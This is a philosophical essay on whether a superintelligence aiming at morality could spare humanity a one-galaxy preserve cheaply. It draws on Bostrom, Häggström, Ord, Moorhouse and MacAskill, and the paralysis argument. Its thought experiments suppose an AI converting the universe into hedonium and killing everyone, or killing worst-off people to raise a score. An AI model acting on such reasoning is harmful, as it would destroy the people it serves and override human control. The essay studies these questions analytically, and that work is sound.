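# How protecting humanity could cost a moral superintelligence most of the achievable value

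## What is the claim that sparing humanity costs only a small share?

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans in practically every field. Philosophers have debated what goal to give one, and one kind of answer is to have it work out what is morally right and do that. Suppose it can also settle other galaxies and use their matter and energy however it judges best. Humans take up resources that might do more good in some other form, so an AI trying to do the most good could have reason to eliminate humanity.

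In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested leaving people one galaxy and using the other hundred billion for the good. This would sacrifice only a minute share of the whole. But the share is that small only if protecting people requires no more than setting aside one galaxy, and there are several ways it might require more.

### Aiming an AI at morality

In chapter 13 of the book, Bostrom looks for a goal that programmers could give an AI without first settling what is valuable. One candidate, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is humanity's extrapolated volition, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. But those wishes might still be morally bad, and somebody has to decide whose wishes count and how easily a majority can overrule the rest.

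The moral rightness target avoids both difficulties. It is an instruction to do whatever is morally right, and it leaves the AI, as the better thinker, to work out what that is. (If there is no moral truth to find, the AI could fall back on extrapolated volition or shut itself down.) The target's weakness is that the right act might be terrible for people. Bostrom grants that this risk is essential to the proposal.

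The moral permissibility target is less demanding. Under it, the AI picks a morally permissible act that humanity's extrapolated volition would prefer. It shuts down in a controlled way if the instruction has no clear meaning, or if building such an AI was wrong. How much less demanding the target is depends on which ethical theory is true. If an act is permissible so long as it respects a few basic constraints, many acts are permissible and the AI can choose among them according to human wishes, but if only the best act is permissible, human wishes can have almost no effect on the choice.

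Bostrom's example of the demanding kind of theory is hedonistic utilitarianism, which he calls hedonistic consequentialism. On this theory, an act is right, and also permissible, if and only if no other feasible act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. Bostrom asks what would happen if the theory were true and the AI knew it, but he does not endorse it.

The AI would then want to fill the universe with hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. Bostrom (2014), in a passage credited to his *Science AMA series*, describes how it might do this. The AI would turn matter into efficient computing hardware and run euphoric digital minds on it. To get more pleasure from the same resources, it could remove the minds' memory, sensory perception, language and executive function, leaving little more than reward circuitry. It could also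 simulate that circuitry coarsely, look up the results of common computations in a table, or let many minds share most of their machinery.

By this standard, most of the resources a human brain uses are wasted, because they go to things like memory, grammar and feeding a body. The AI would have no reason to keep human brains running, even as simulations, and Bostrom concludes that probably everyone dies. This follows whether the AI aims for what is morally right or only for what is morally permissible, because on this theory the two are the same. People would also lose more than the rest of an ordinary lifespan, since a friendly superintelligence could have given them far longer and richer lives.

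### The Milky Way preserve

Bostrom then points out that the AI could achieve a "nearly-as-great good (in fractional terms)" with much less sacrifice by people. It could convert almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium but set aside a small preserve, say the Milky Way. A hundred billion galaxies would still be devoted to maximising pleasure. In the remaining one, humans and other animals could thrive in civilisations that last for billions of years, and perhaps develop into something better than human. Bostrom says he would be inclined to prefer this option.

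On the theory Bostrom supposes true, an act that falls short of the maximum by one galaxy, or even by a teaspoon of hedonium, is wrong, and an AI under either target would reject it. He is therefore not predicting that a moral AI would spare humanity because doing so gives up so little value. He accepts this result, and writes that anyone who prefers the preserve lacks an "unconditional lexically dominant preference" for acting permissibly. Such a preference settles every comparison in which it makes a difference, as the first letter does in alphabetical order, and other considerations only break ties. Bostrom thinks one can give that up and still place great weight on morality.

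The preserve is a compromise with morality, and an impermissible one if hedonistic utilitarianism is true. Sparing people would need no justification under a theory that forbids killing them for a greater good. But designers who wanted the preserve regardless of what morality requires would have to write it into the AI's goal. They would have to define a human domain, meaning the people, places and resources that the AI must leave to humanity. Bostrom offers no wording for such a goal.

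He also assumes that everything outside the preserve goes to the best possible use, which is why the good achieved is nearly as great. A moral rightness target with a single exception for the human domain would ensure this. A moral permissibility target would not, because the AI would do what humanity prefers among the permissible acts. If morality permits a great deal, humanity may prefer something well short of the best for the other galaxies too, so the loss could be large even if the preserve is small.

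### How many galaxies there are to divide

The reachable universe consists of the galaxies that a civilisation leaving Earth could still get to. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so even light that sets out today will never reach the most distant galaxies. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) uses the term "affectable universe" for the region that people could still influence. He puts its radius at 16.5 billion light years and says it contains about 20 billion galaxies.

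The radius comes from an integral, which *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) sets out as follows, with the speed of light equal to 1:

R = ∫ dt / a(t), from today to the infinite future.

Here a(t) is the scale of space at time t relative to its scale today. Light keeps travelling forever, but each later stretch of its path corresponds to a smaller distance at today's scale, because space has expanded in the meantime. In the standard cosmological model a(t) eventually grows exponentially, so the total distance at today's scale is finite. The 2022 paper gives about 16.6 billion light years, which is trivially different from Ord's figure.

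Bostrom does not explain how he got his figure of a hundred billion. He probably borrowed a familiar round number for the galaxies in the observable universe, the region from which light has had time to reach Earth. That region has a radius of 46.4 billion light years, and Ord calculates that less than 5 per cent of the galaxies in it are still within reach. Ord complains that many discussions confuse the observable universe with the reachable part of it. Bostrom did know the difference. In an endnote elsewhere in the same book, he estimates that only about six billion galaxies are reachable, even at the speed of light.

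It hardly matters to the argument whether the preserve is one galaxy in twenty billion or one in a hundred billion, because both shares are negligible. Energy is perhaps a fairer measure than the number of galaxies, and the Milky Way produces more of it than the average galaxy. Ord puts its output at about 4 × 10³⁷ watts and that of the whole affectable universe at about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, so a preserve the size of the Milky Way would take about a billionth of the total.

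Travel speed makes more of a difference. A civilisation that moves at a fraction F of the speed of light gets F times as far, so it reaches F³ times as much matter. At a tenth of light speed, twenty billion galaxies shrink to twenty million. Below about 0.2 per cent of light speed, which is the escape velocity of the Milky Way from Earth's position, a civilisation may never leave its home galaxy. Setting aside the Milky Way would then mean giving up everything within reach, so the share given up in Bostrom's bargain is small only if the AI can cross intergalactic space.

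### A scale for the loss

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, use gambles to measure how good a future would be. They assign 0 to near-term extinction and 1 to a best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future has a value of 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between the two, and 0.9 if it is as good as a 90 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. They call a future "mostly great" if its value is at least 0.5, but they concede that this threshold has no special significance, since going from 0.1 to 0.2 adds as much value as going from 0.45 to 0.55. They also concede that, on some reasonable moral views, value cannot be quantified at all.

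Achievable value is value on a scale of this sort, except that zero has to stand for extinction with no worthwhile successor. This adjustment goes beyond their essay, and it is needed because every human dies in Bostrom's example, yet the outcome is the best feasible future, and scores 1, if hedonistic utilitarianism is true. Retained value is the value that remains once humanity is protected, and "most value lost" means a retained value below 0.5. Suppose that value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use (a large assumption), and that whatever people do with the Milky Way counts for nothing. If the Milky Way is set aside for humanity, retained value is still 0.999999999.

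### Häggström's objection

In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) thinks that the phrase "in fractional terms" obscures how much would be lost. He imagines Bostrom finishing the superintelligence's programming and choosing between a universe filled with hedonium and one filled with hedonium everywhere except in the Milky Way. The two worlds differ only in that galaxy, which might hold 10²⁴ thriving beings or 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. By this reckoning, choosing the smaller number would be a wrong many orders of magnitude greater than any other ever committed on Earth. Häggström asks how anyone could reconcile that choice with placing great weight on morality. In a footnote, he compares the fractional argument to excusing a murder on the ground that more than seven billion other people are still alive. He adds that he shares Bostrom's preference for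 sparing the Milky Way and might fall for the fractional argument himself.

His arithmetic is compatible with Bostrom's. If a galaxy like the Milky Way can hold 10⁴⁵ happy beings, a billion times its resources can hold 10⁵⁴. The preserve would reduce that number by one billionth, which is still 10⁴⁵ beings. Expressing the loss as a fraction of the total doesn't make it any smaller, so a small fraction cannot make a wrong act permissible.

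Some readers found the objection heartless. In *Superintelligence 24*, an online discussion of this part of the book hosted by Katja Grace (2015), a commenter called diegocaleiro protested that people who had built a moral AI, and so filled more than 99.9 per cent of the universe with good, had surely earned a garden of their own. The commenter also argued that in an infinite universe, adding a finite amount of good might make no moral difference. Another reader answered that no finite act would then matter. This seems right, and it would leave the AI with no more reason to fill the other galaxies than to spare this one.

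diegocaleiro had a better argument about chances: humanity may be likelier to get the AI right if its descendants are to keep some of the resources. Bostrom has a similar thought. If the morally best plan is so demanding that nobody will carry it out, it may be morally better to promote a plan that is nearly ideal and has a real prospect of success.

Fractions are well suited to that comparison. On the scale built from gambles, a certain 0.999999999 is exactly as good as a gamble on the full 1 with a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction. Suppose that claiming the last galaxy would raise the risk of total failure by more than that, because people would fight the project or make mistakes in a rush to finish it. The preserve is then the better choice, even if one counts beings, as Häggström does, since both sides of the comparison scale together. Ord reasons similarly about the galaxies that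 cosmic expansion carries out of reach. He writes that the absolute losses are beyond ordinary comprehension, but "for most purposes it is the relative scale that matters", because a tiny improvement in the odds or in the quality of everything else would make up for them.

Häggström's programmer, however, faces no such risk and can choose either world. On the theory in question, one is better by nearly 10⁴⁵ beings. The fraction is useful for deciding how readily to trade the Milky Way for other things that matter, such as better odds of success. When nothing else is at stake, the fraction being small doesn't justify choosing the worse world.

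Almost any other consideration would outweigh a loss of one billionth of the achievable value, but a loss of half or more would weigh seriously against nearly all of them. Distance alone may not be enough to prevent a loss that large. Another commenter in Grace's discussion liked the idea of dividing up the galaxies but suspected that some moral systems cannot coexist even in different ones. A civilisation devoted to noble struggle, for example, might contain more suffering than happiness, and someone who cares above all about suffering would object to it wherever it was.

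## When does a small share of resources cost only a small share of value?

Bostrom's preserve costs so little because everything outside it goes to the best possible use, at once and for good. If any of that fails, the size of the preserve is a poor guide to the loss. A single formula can keep track of the possibilities. It is bookkeeping for this one question and does not come from the literature:

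R = t × p × [(1 − s) × q + s × h]

R is retained value, and s is the share of resources in the human domain. q is the value-efficiency of resources outside the domain, which is 1 if the AI can put them to the best possible use and 0 if it can do nothing good with them. h is the value-efficiency of resources inside the domain, measured on the same scale, and it is negative if human life does more harm than good. t is the expected share of the opportunity left after any delay, and p is the chance that nothing later destroys what the AI has built outside the domain.

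Suppose humanity keeps one galaxy out of 20 billion, so s is 5 × 10⁻¹¹. If q, t and p are all 1 and h is 0, then R is 1 − s and the loss is 5 × 10⁻¹¹. A positive h would make the loss smaller.

If q falls to 0.01 and h stays at 0, at least 99 per cent of the value is lost whatever the size of s, even if people get no resources. A rule meant to protect people on Earth could have this effect by restricting what the superintelligence does in galaxies that no human will ever visit.

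| Term | Favourable case | Value at which this term alone halves R | Question that concerns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.5 | Could humanity come to claim most of the reachable universe? |
| q | 1 | 0.5 | Would a ban on harming people leave the AI anything to do? Could moral limits rule out the best use of every galaxy? |
| h | 0 | about −10 billion | What if human life counts as a net negative? |
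| t | 1 | 0.5 | How much would be lost while humanity negotiates? |
| p | 1 | 0.5 | Could a free human domain endanger everything outside it? |

The figure for h is extreme because the human galaxy is so small that each unit of resources in it would have to do ten billion times as much harm as the best use does good. Far less has to go wrong with the other terms for most of the value to be lost, and smaller shortfalls in several of them multiply. If q, t and p are each 0.79, R is about 0.49, so more than half the value is lost without any single disaster.

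MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, uses a simpler product of this kind to approximate the expected value of the future. He multiplies the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century by the expected value of the future if that loss doesn't happen. Multiplying expected values is only safe when the underlying quantities are independent. For example, a long negotiation might lower t but raise p if it produced a settlement that prevented a later war.

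A low R counts against sparing humanity only if R would be higher without the protection. An AI that misunderstood what is good might reach a q of only 0.01 with or without people around, and keeping the preserve would then lose almost no additional value.

### Value that adds up galaxy by galaxy

The formula is correct only if value is linear. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe linear views as separable, meaning that at a large enough scale, one can divide the universe into parcels, value each parcel by itself and add up the results. Total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, is the standard example.

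On such a view, the human galaxy is worth very little by itself. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that if an ideal society filled the Milky Way and nobody put the other galaxies to good use, the future would reach one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. Setting the galaxy aside as a preserve therefore loses very little value. But a rule that kept the AI out of every other galaxy would set q to 0 and cap R at 5 × 10⁻¹¹, however well people lived.

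In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, Moorhouse cautioned that a future worth only a tiny fraction of the best feasible one could still contain real joy and freedom, possibly far exceeding all the good that people have enjoyed so far.

Value might also grow faster or slower than resources. If it grew with the square of the resources well used, giving up one galaxy in 20 billion would lose twice that share of the value, or about one part in 10 billion. Value would have to grow with roughly the 14-billionth power of resources for that one galaxy to account for half of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill find all faster-than-linear views very implausible, partly because they would justify a high risk of extinction for the chance of settling space slightly sooner. If value grows more slowly than resources, the last galaxy adds less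 than its share, so setting aside the preserve loses less value than the formula implies.

Even a total utilitarian might get diminishing returns from resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a total utilitarian could try to maximise the chance of producing infinite value, or could seek deals with beings who may be simulating our universe or with distant civilisations, where each side acts on its prediction of the other (acausal trade). The utilitarian would make the most promising attempts first, so each extra galaxy would add less. A low q could still be ruinous, because the resources would have to serve a very specific and unusual purpose.

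### Value with a ceiling

If value is linear in resources, a tiny chance of a near-best future can be better than a guaranteed utopia, which many people find hard to accept. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. This utopia takes up one star system out of about 10²². On a linear view, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is therefore better than a guarantee of the utopia by a factor of something like 10¹⁷. Someone with a linear view of what is good can still think it wrong to take such gambles, but even the claim that the gamble is better seems mistaken. An upper bound on value would avoid this implication.

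If value has an upper bound, the bound most naturally applies to the whole universe, including the parts that nobody from Earth will ever reach. On leading theories, the whole universe is far larger than the observable part and may be infinite, so it probably contains a vast number of alien civilisations. Earth's descendants can then change the total value only slightly, and a smooth value function is nearly a straight line over such a small range. Value is therefore still approximately linear in the resources that humanity or its AI can reach, and Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the bound makes almost no practical difference.

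Whether this argument holds depends on how value approaches its upper bound. Suppose the universe already contains a thousand times as much good as anyone from Earth could add, and its value is x/(x + 1), where x is the total good and one unit is the most that Earth could add. Adding half a unit then achieves about 50.02 per cent of the possible gain, so value is almost linear in what Earth adds. But suppose the value is instead 1 − 2^(−x), so that each further unit of good halves the remaining distance to the bound. This curve has the same shape wherever one starts on it, so good that already exists elsewhere does not make it any straighter. If x counts star systems, our returns diminish just as quickly as if we were alone. The argument therefore requires value to approach its bound gradually on the scale of the whole universe. That seems a fair requirement, since on the steeper curve a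 populous universe would already be almost at its bound.

Someone who wants the bound to matter can apply it to the difference humanity makes, regardless of what happens elsewhere. One such curve is f(x) = 1 − 2^(−x), where x is the good that comes from Earth, measured in star systems that each hold a common-sense utopia. One star system is then worth 0.5 and ten are worth 0.999, out of a maximum of 1. The reachable universe has about 10²² stars, so nearly all of them would add almost no value.

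On this view, setting aside the preserve loses almost no value, as long as nothing bad offsets the good. A q of 0.01 also loses almost nothing, because a hundredth of 10²² star systems is still vastly more than ten. The AI could give humanity all but ten star systems, or never leave home if people in the Milky Way lived well. Only an early risk of losing everything would reduce expected value as much as before, since a one-in-five chance of ending up with nothing removes a fifth of it on any curve.

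But judging an act by the difference it makes leads to odd choices under uncertainty. Suppose that the rest of the universe contains either 0 or 10 units of good, with equal probability. A steady plan adds 5 units in either case, for a total of 5 or 15. A lopsided plan adds 16 units if there are 0 elsewhere and destroys 4 if there are 10, for a total of 16 or 6. The lopsided plan is better for the universe, because totals of 6 and 16 are higher than 5 and 15 at the same odds. Yet the steady plan scores much higher on the curve above, because adding 16 units instead of 5 brings hardly any extra value, while the possible loss of 4 is serious. This violates stochastic dominance, which Moorhouse and MacAskill count as a major problem for difference-making views.

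### Adding up goods and bads

So far x has counted only good things. A human domain may also contain suffering, and there are two ways to count it. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads (b) from the goods (g) and then applies the curve, which gives f(g − b). Separate aggregation applies the curve to each and then combines the results, which gives f(g) − f(b) if bads count as heavily as goods.

The two methods disagree even when the quantities are small. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future that has 10 units of good and 1 of bad with one that has 5 units of good and nothing bad. Using the curve above, joint aggregation ranks the mixed future higher, with f(9) = 0.998 compared to f(5) = 0.969. Separate aggregation ranks it lower, at 0.999 − 0.5 = 0.499 compared to 0.969, because the value of the goods is already close to its bound while the first unit of bad subtracts 0.5.

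At the scale of the cosmos the effect is drastic. Fill all 10²² star systems with good things except for one, and fill that one with things as bad as a common-sense utopia is good. The goods come to practically 1, the bads come to 0.5, and the total is 0.5. A second bad star system brings it down to 0.25, and with ten it is 0.001. MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), the collected edition of the series to which the essay belongs, has the same threshold. If as little as one resource in 10²² goes to bads instead of goods, the future is no longer mostly great. The same share of the world's wealth, $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent. (The essay has less than a ten-millionth of a cent, which looks like a slip for a dollar.)

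Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument applies straightforwardly to an AI that spares humanity, though they don't discuss that case. On a separate view, goods and bads within the human galaxy don't cancel, so the future could lose half of all its value if one part in 500 billion of that galaxy's resources went to bads. If one part in a hundred did, the bads would fill five billion star systems, and the whole future would be worth no more than extinction. This is the clearest case in which a tiny share of resources causes an enormous loss of value. Raising h can't prevent the loss, which could occur even if people in the human galaxy were very happy on average.

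The loss comes from the suffering, however, and a surviving humanity need not suffer on that scale. If the AI could prevent nearly all of it without taking away what makes the domain worth having, sparing people would again sacrifice little value. Leaving them free to create new misery would sacrifice much more. The loss also depends on how many bads exist elsewhere in the universe. If the AI's own galaxies already contained ten star systems' worth, the total value would be down to 0.001 and the human galaxy could reduce it very little further.

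A reader called OscarD raised a good objection in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay by MacAskill and finm (2025) (finm is Moorhouse's username). He found separate aggregation implausible because it is hard to say whether the units are moments, whole lives or galaxies. The choice would decide what happens to the human domain. If the units are whole lives, a happy life that includes some toothache counts as a good, and a galaxy of such lives may contain no bads at all. If the units are moments, every toothache counts as a bad, and over billions of years the bads could easily add up to a star system's worth.

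A bound on bads causes trouble as well. In a world already close to the limit of badness, a separate view could favour adding any amount of further misery for the sake of a little extra happiness, because the misery would hardly register. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is totally wrong, and they regard separate views with no meaningful lower bound as perhaps the least implausible of the bounded ones. Without the lower bound, though, the human galaxy becomes a greater danger. A little suffering would still cost about as much as before, but enough of it could make the future far worse than extinction. (Views that give suffering absolute priority go further still.)

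Joint aggregation is much more favorable to humanity. If a hundredth of the human galaxy went to bads, the net good would still be close to 10²² star systems, and f would be practically 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that a view of this type, with a low bound on the difference humanity makes, would probably be what they call easygoing, meaning that many quite different futures would count as nearly the best.

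Their main objection to joint views is what they call scale tipping. Suppose that one unit of good makes up for one unit of bad, and that a future contains a million galaxies of each. The two cancel, so the future is worth no more than extinction. Add one common-sense utopia around a single star, and the value on the curve above jumps from 0 to 0.5. It seems absurd for one happy star system to matter that much when there are a million galaxies of misery. A human domain could also cause a jump like this, up or down, but only if the AI had left the rest of the universe almost perfectly balanced between good and bad, and a competent AI would leave it far from that balance.

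OscarD suggested avoiding scale tipping by multiplying the average welfare of individuals by a function of their number that grows more and more slowly, while letting bad futures get worse in proportion to their size. One more happy galaxy among countless others would then hardly change either the average or the number, so scale tipping could not occur. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed the simplest view of this sort. On that view, leaving humanity a galaxy would lose little value, since even a population with much lower welfare would move the average by at most roughly its share. But a restriction that made everyone outside that galaxy less happy would lose a lot of value, because larger numbers could not make up for a lower average.

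MacAskill agreed that the proposal avoids scale tipping, but he listed three other problems. It has to apply to the difference humanity makes, or it becomes linear in practice. It isn't separable, so the value of one region depends on what exists elsewhere. And it would probably make near-term extinction look very good in expectation. This third problem affects any joint view on which futures can be much worse than the best future is good, because a small chance of a terrible future then outweighs a large chance of a wonderful one. Such a view would be an odd basis for leaving humanity a galaxy, since it might favour having no future at all.

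Moorhouse was less dismissive of limited ambitions in the 2026 thread. He described someone who wants their own region arranged as they like and the rest of the universe free of anything repugnant, and who expects to get both, perhaps through trade. He wrote that such views may be less tenable than they look but are "not totally doomed". The preserve would suit this person very well, provided they don't find hedonium repugnant.

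### Value as a product of factors

A future can also lose most of its value through a single flaw if its value is the product of several factors. Moorhouse and MacAskill give happiness, autonomy and diversity as possible factors. A near-zero score on one factor makes the product small, however good the other scores are. For example, scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021.

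In their toy model, the value of the future is the product of N independent random factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the expected product is 2^(−N). With five factors, the expected value is about 0.03, and a future better than three quarters of the others scores only 0.034. The authors give the best feasible future a score of 0.48, taking it in this example to be the one at the 99.9th percentile. But their own definition uses the 99.99th percentile, where the product is about 0.64. By that definition, the future that scores 0.034 achieves about 5 per cent of the best feasible value.

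One reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* wondered whether much of the possible value might lie above the 99.99th percentile. In the toy model some of it does, since the 99.99th percentile scores 0.64 and a perfect future scores 1. An AI that deliberately aimed for the best future could exceed that percentile. When judging how much value is lost by protecting humanity, the top of the scale should therefore be the best future such an AI could achieve.

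Moorhouse and MacAskill do not ask how a human preserve would affect the value of the future if that value is a product of several factors. The effect depends on what the factors describe. Total utilitarianism multiplies how much there is by how good it is, but setting aside one galaxy reduces the amount by a fraction of only 5 × 10⁻¹¹ and doesn't change the quality elsewhere. A small human domain causes a large loss only if its mere existence can lower a factor for the whole universe. Suppose that one factor is whether the world is just, and that keeping people in a galaxy of their own while an AI rules everything else cuts that factor from 1 to 0.4. The future then loses 60 per cent of its value, and making the domain smaller would not reduce the loss.

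Protecting humanity could also increase total value. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a universe of nearly identical lives, each optimised for wellbeing, might lose almost all its value if diversity matters. A universe of hedonium is one example. If diversity depends on how many different kinds of life exist, a single human galaxy could add more variety than the 20 billion others combined, and destroying it would lose more value than protecting it. One galaxy is too small to have much effect if diversity depends instead on how resources are divided among those kinds.

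The assumption that the factors are independent is doubtful, and it is much of the reason the model's expected value is so low. If the five factors always moved together, each would still average 0.5, but their expected product would rise from 0.03 to 0.17. Moorhouse made the general point in reply to a comment by Carl Shulman. Shulman had objected that if value depended on a great many fragile factors, any intervention would still leave many of them wrong, and the result would remain extremely poor. He thought it was far more valuable to work on worlds in which things systematically go right. MacAskill answered that the objection held for a hundred factors but perhaps not for five.

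A moral superintelligence would presumably get most of the factors right together, which would put us in the kind of world Shulman had in mind. Damage from a human domain destroys the most value in that world, because halving one factor removes half of whatever value is left. That loss is large if everything else is nearly perfect, and very small if several other factors are already close to zero.

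A reader in the 2026 thread questioned whether anyone should aim for such a narrow target. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect people to have trouble reaching it, so society might do better to aim for very good futures that are easier to reach. This is sensible advice for human institutions, but it is less obviously right for an AI that, by assumption, can hit the target.

### The worst-off and the gap between lives

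One of the possible moral catastrophes Moorhouse and MacAskill list closely resembles Bostrom's preserve. Some people live short, limited, natural human lives, while others live extraordinarily long and wonderful ones as enhanced or digital beings. Such a world could be a moral catastrophe, they write, if inequality is bad in itself. They don't say how the badness depends on the number of people on each side, and how much value would be lost by keeping a small human domain depends almost entirely on that.

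The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality, takes into account how many people are worse off. It is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. Suppose that one being in 20 billion has a welfare of zero and all the others are equally well off. The coefficient is then 5 × 10⁻¹¹, the same as the human share of the population. In practice it would probably be lower, because an AI could presumably run far more minds on a galaxy's resources than people would. By this measure, a small human domain causes negligible inequality. But someone who cares about the distance between the best life and the worst will get the same answer whether the domain holds a trillion people or one.

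On a stricter view, a world's value depends only on the welfare of its worst-off member, so the size of the human share is irrelevant. If every digital mind has a welfare of 100 and one person in the human galaxy has a welfare of 10, the world scores 10. Without that person it would score 100, so one human would reduce the value of 20 billion galaxies by 90 per cent.

There are several circumstances in which the human domain would not lower the score. The AI might lift the worst human life to the level of the worst digital one, which would be trivial for it if people accepted the help. There might already be someone just as badly off outside the domain. Or the view might cover the whole of history, in which case the worst life ever lived has probably ended already. No human domain could then lower the score unless it produced a life that was worse still. (A variant of the view breaks ties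 by looking at the next-worst life, and so on upwards. On that variant the domain could still matter, but only after all the more miserable lives of the past had tied.)

An ugly implication of this view is that painlessly killing the worst-off person raises the score, even if that person was happy and wanted to live. An AI that held the view would have a reason to kill people because they were less happy than others. One could reply that death makes a life go worse, so killing lowers the victim's score instead of removing it. But then the lowered scores of people killed to make room for hedonium would also count against creating it. A concern for equality faces a related objection, since making the digital minds as badly off as the humans would close the gap without benefiting anyone.

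### An AI that is unsure which view is right

A superintelligence might be uncertain which of these views is correct. Suppose it gives linear value and separate aggregation equal credence, and expects one star system's worth of bads in the human galaxy. If it assigns extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1 on both views, its expected loss is the average of 5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 0.5, or about 0.25.

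The version of the essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* argues against fixing the scale this way because doing so has an absurd consequence. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. For someone using the 0-to-1 scale, this news would have cut the influence of unbounded views on everyday choices by a factor of more than a billion, because any familiar benefit had become a much smaller part of the best feasible future.

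They prefer either to equalise how widely the value of possible futures varies on each view, or to compare views pair by pair on matters where the two seem to agree. Under both methods, the difference in value between extinction and the best future is larger on the unbounded view than on the bounded ones. Suppose linear value and separate aggregation agree on how much good there is in one star system. The best future is then worth 10²² star systems on the linear view and about two on the bounded view. With equal credence in the two views, the expected loss from the preserve is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ of everything at stake, which is again a very small share.

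Moorhouse and MacAskill do not claim to have settled how to make such comparisons, and they mention a way to resist the result. Someone who didn't yet know what the world was like might want an unbounded view to have the most influence in worlds where far more value is achievable than in ours, perhaps an infinite amount. That view would then have very little influence in our world, and the AI would have to take the risk of suffering in the human galaxy seriously.

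## Would a ban on harming people leave a superintelligence anything to do?

Designers who wanted to spare humanity could tell the AI to do whatever is morally best, except that it must never harm people. This is a harm constraint, a rule against doing harm even when the harm would produce more good. Almost everything anyone does eventually harms somebody. If the constraint covers those eventual harms, the AI may be unable to leave the solar system, even though people live on only one planet. The value-efficiency of resources outside the human domain, q, would then be 0 in every galaxy.

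The philosopher William D'Alessandro considered this kind of design in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (2024) and an earlier draft, *Is Deontological AI Safe?* (2023). Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. The design adds rules such as "Never kill people" to an AI's moral principles and tells it to choose the morally best option that breaks none of those rules. D'Alessandro denies that this is an easy way to make an AI both moral and safe, partly because nobody has found a satisfactory way to apply an absolute rule to acts that might do harm.

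Harms that are certain to occur but impossible to trace raise an older problem. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue in *The Paralysis Argument* that ordinary deontological principles imply, absurdly, that people should do as little as possible. Their argument is about humans, but it applies to an AI with few changes.

### From a trip to the supermarket to paralysis

A tiny change in timing can alter who is born. A typical ejaculation contains about 200 million sperm, and a few milliseconds can change which one fertilises the egg. Anyone who drives to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, and if one of them was going to conceive a child that day, a different child will probably be born. That child will alter the timing of other conceptions, so the number of people who exist only because of the drive keeps growing.

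Some of these people will kill somebody. According to figures that MacAskill and Mogensen cite, the average American motorist has three or four road accidents in a lifetime, and three accidents in a thousand are fatal. Sooner or later someone dies in a crash that would not have occurred if the driver had stayed at home, and someone else survives because the motorist who would have killed them was never born. Over time, the deaths caused and the deaths averted could each reach thousands or even millions, and nobody has reason to expect more of one than the other.

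If only outcomes matter, a harm and an equal benefit cancel out. Deontologists usually accept two principles that imply otherwise. The doctrine of doing and allowing holds that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing an equal harm. The harm-benefit asymmetry holds that reasons against doing harm are also stronger than reasons for providing an equal benefit. Philippa Foot's rescue example shows why deontologists need both. A driver can save five people from the incoming tide only by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think the driver must stop. But driving on would actively save five people as well as kill one, so the doctrine of doing and allowing isn't enough to justify stopping.

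MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate the result with the Dice of Fortuna, a pair of enchanted dice sealed in a box. Nobody knows how many sides they have. You get a dollar for shaking the box. A below-average roll saves a life, and any other roll kills someone. A deontologist should refuse to shake it, because the chance of saving a life doesn't make up for the chance of killing someone, and a dollar hardly helps. Driving to the supermarket is like rolling the dice many times, with groceries in place of the dollar.

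People will also die if you stay at home, but then you merely allow their deaths. You also merely allow the benefits, but that is no worse than producing them yourself. Suppose you could use the only vial of a drug to save one person, or let somebody else use it to save five. You should obviously let the other person save the five. Acting therefore makes the harms morally worse without making the benefits morally better.

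The paper gives no formula, but its reasoning can be written as one. Suppose each unit of harm an agent causes counts k times as much as a unit of benefit, with k greater than 1, while harm it merely allows counts only once. If an act has a direct benefit of b, and its indirect effects include G units of harm and G units of benefit, it scores b + G − kG, which equals b − (k − 1)G. Doing nothing merely allows the harms, so it scores G − G, or 0. The act is therefore permissible only if b is at least (k − 1)G. If k is 2 and a shopping trip indirectly causes a thousand deaths and averts a thousand, the trip must directly save a thousand lives to be permissible. Even rescuing a child may be impermissible, because the rescuer becomes partly responsible for everything the child and its descendants go on to do.

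MacAskill and Mogensen compare the conclusion to the Jain ideal of *sallekhana*, in which a devout person sits motionless until they starve. They take the conclusion's absurdity as a reason to revise the principles or find some other way out, rather than recommending it. They also consider retreating to a bomb shelter in Utah, where one could act freely without disturbing anybody, but buying the shelter, travelling there and stocking it would disturb people first.

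### An AI that advises billions of people

An AI that gave advice would alter far more people's days than a driver does. If each person has one child in a lifetime of 80 years, a person conceives a child on about one day in 29,000. (MacAskill and Mogensen put the figure at 700,000 days, but that appears to be the number of hours.) An AI that slightly altered a billion people's days would therefore change who was conceived about 34,000 times a day. At the American accident rates, those 34,000 people would be involved in about 350 fatal crashes over their lives. The people who would otherwise have been born would have been in about as many, but the harm constraint doesn't let the AI offset one set of crashes against the other.

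Keeping quiet would not help much. If the AI never spoke to anyone but began taking Mercury apart for building material, the news alone would change what almost everyone did that evening.

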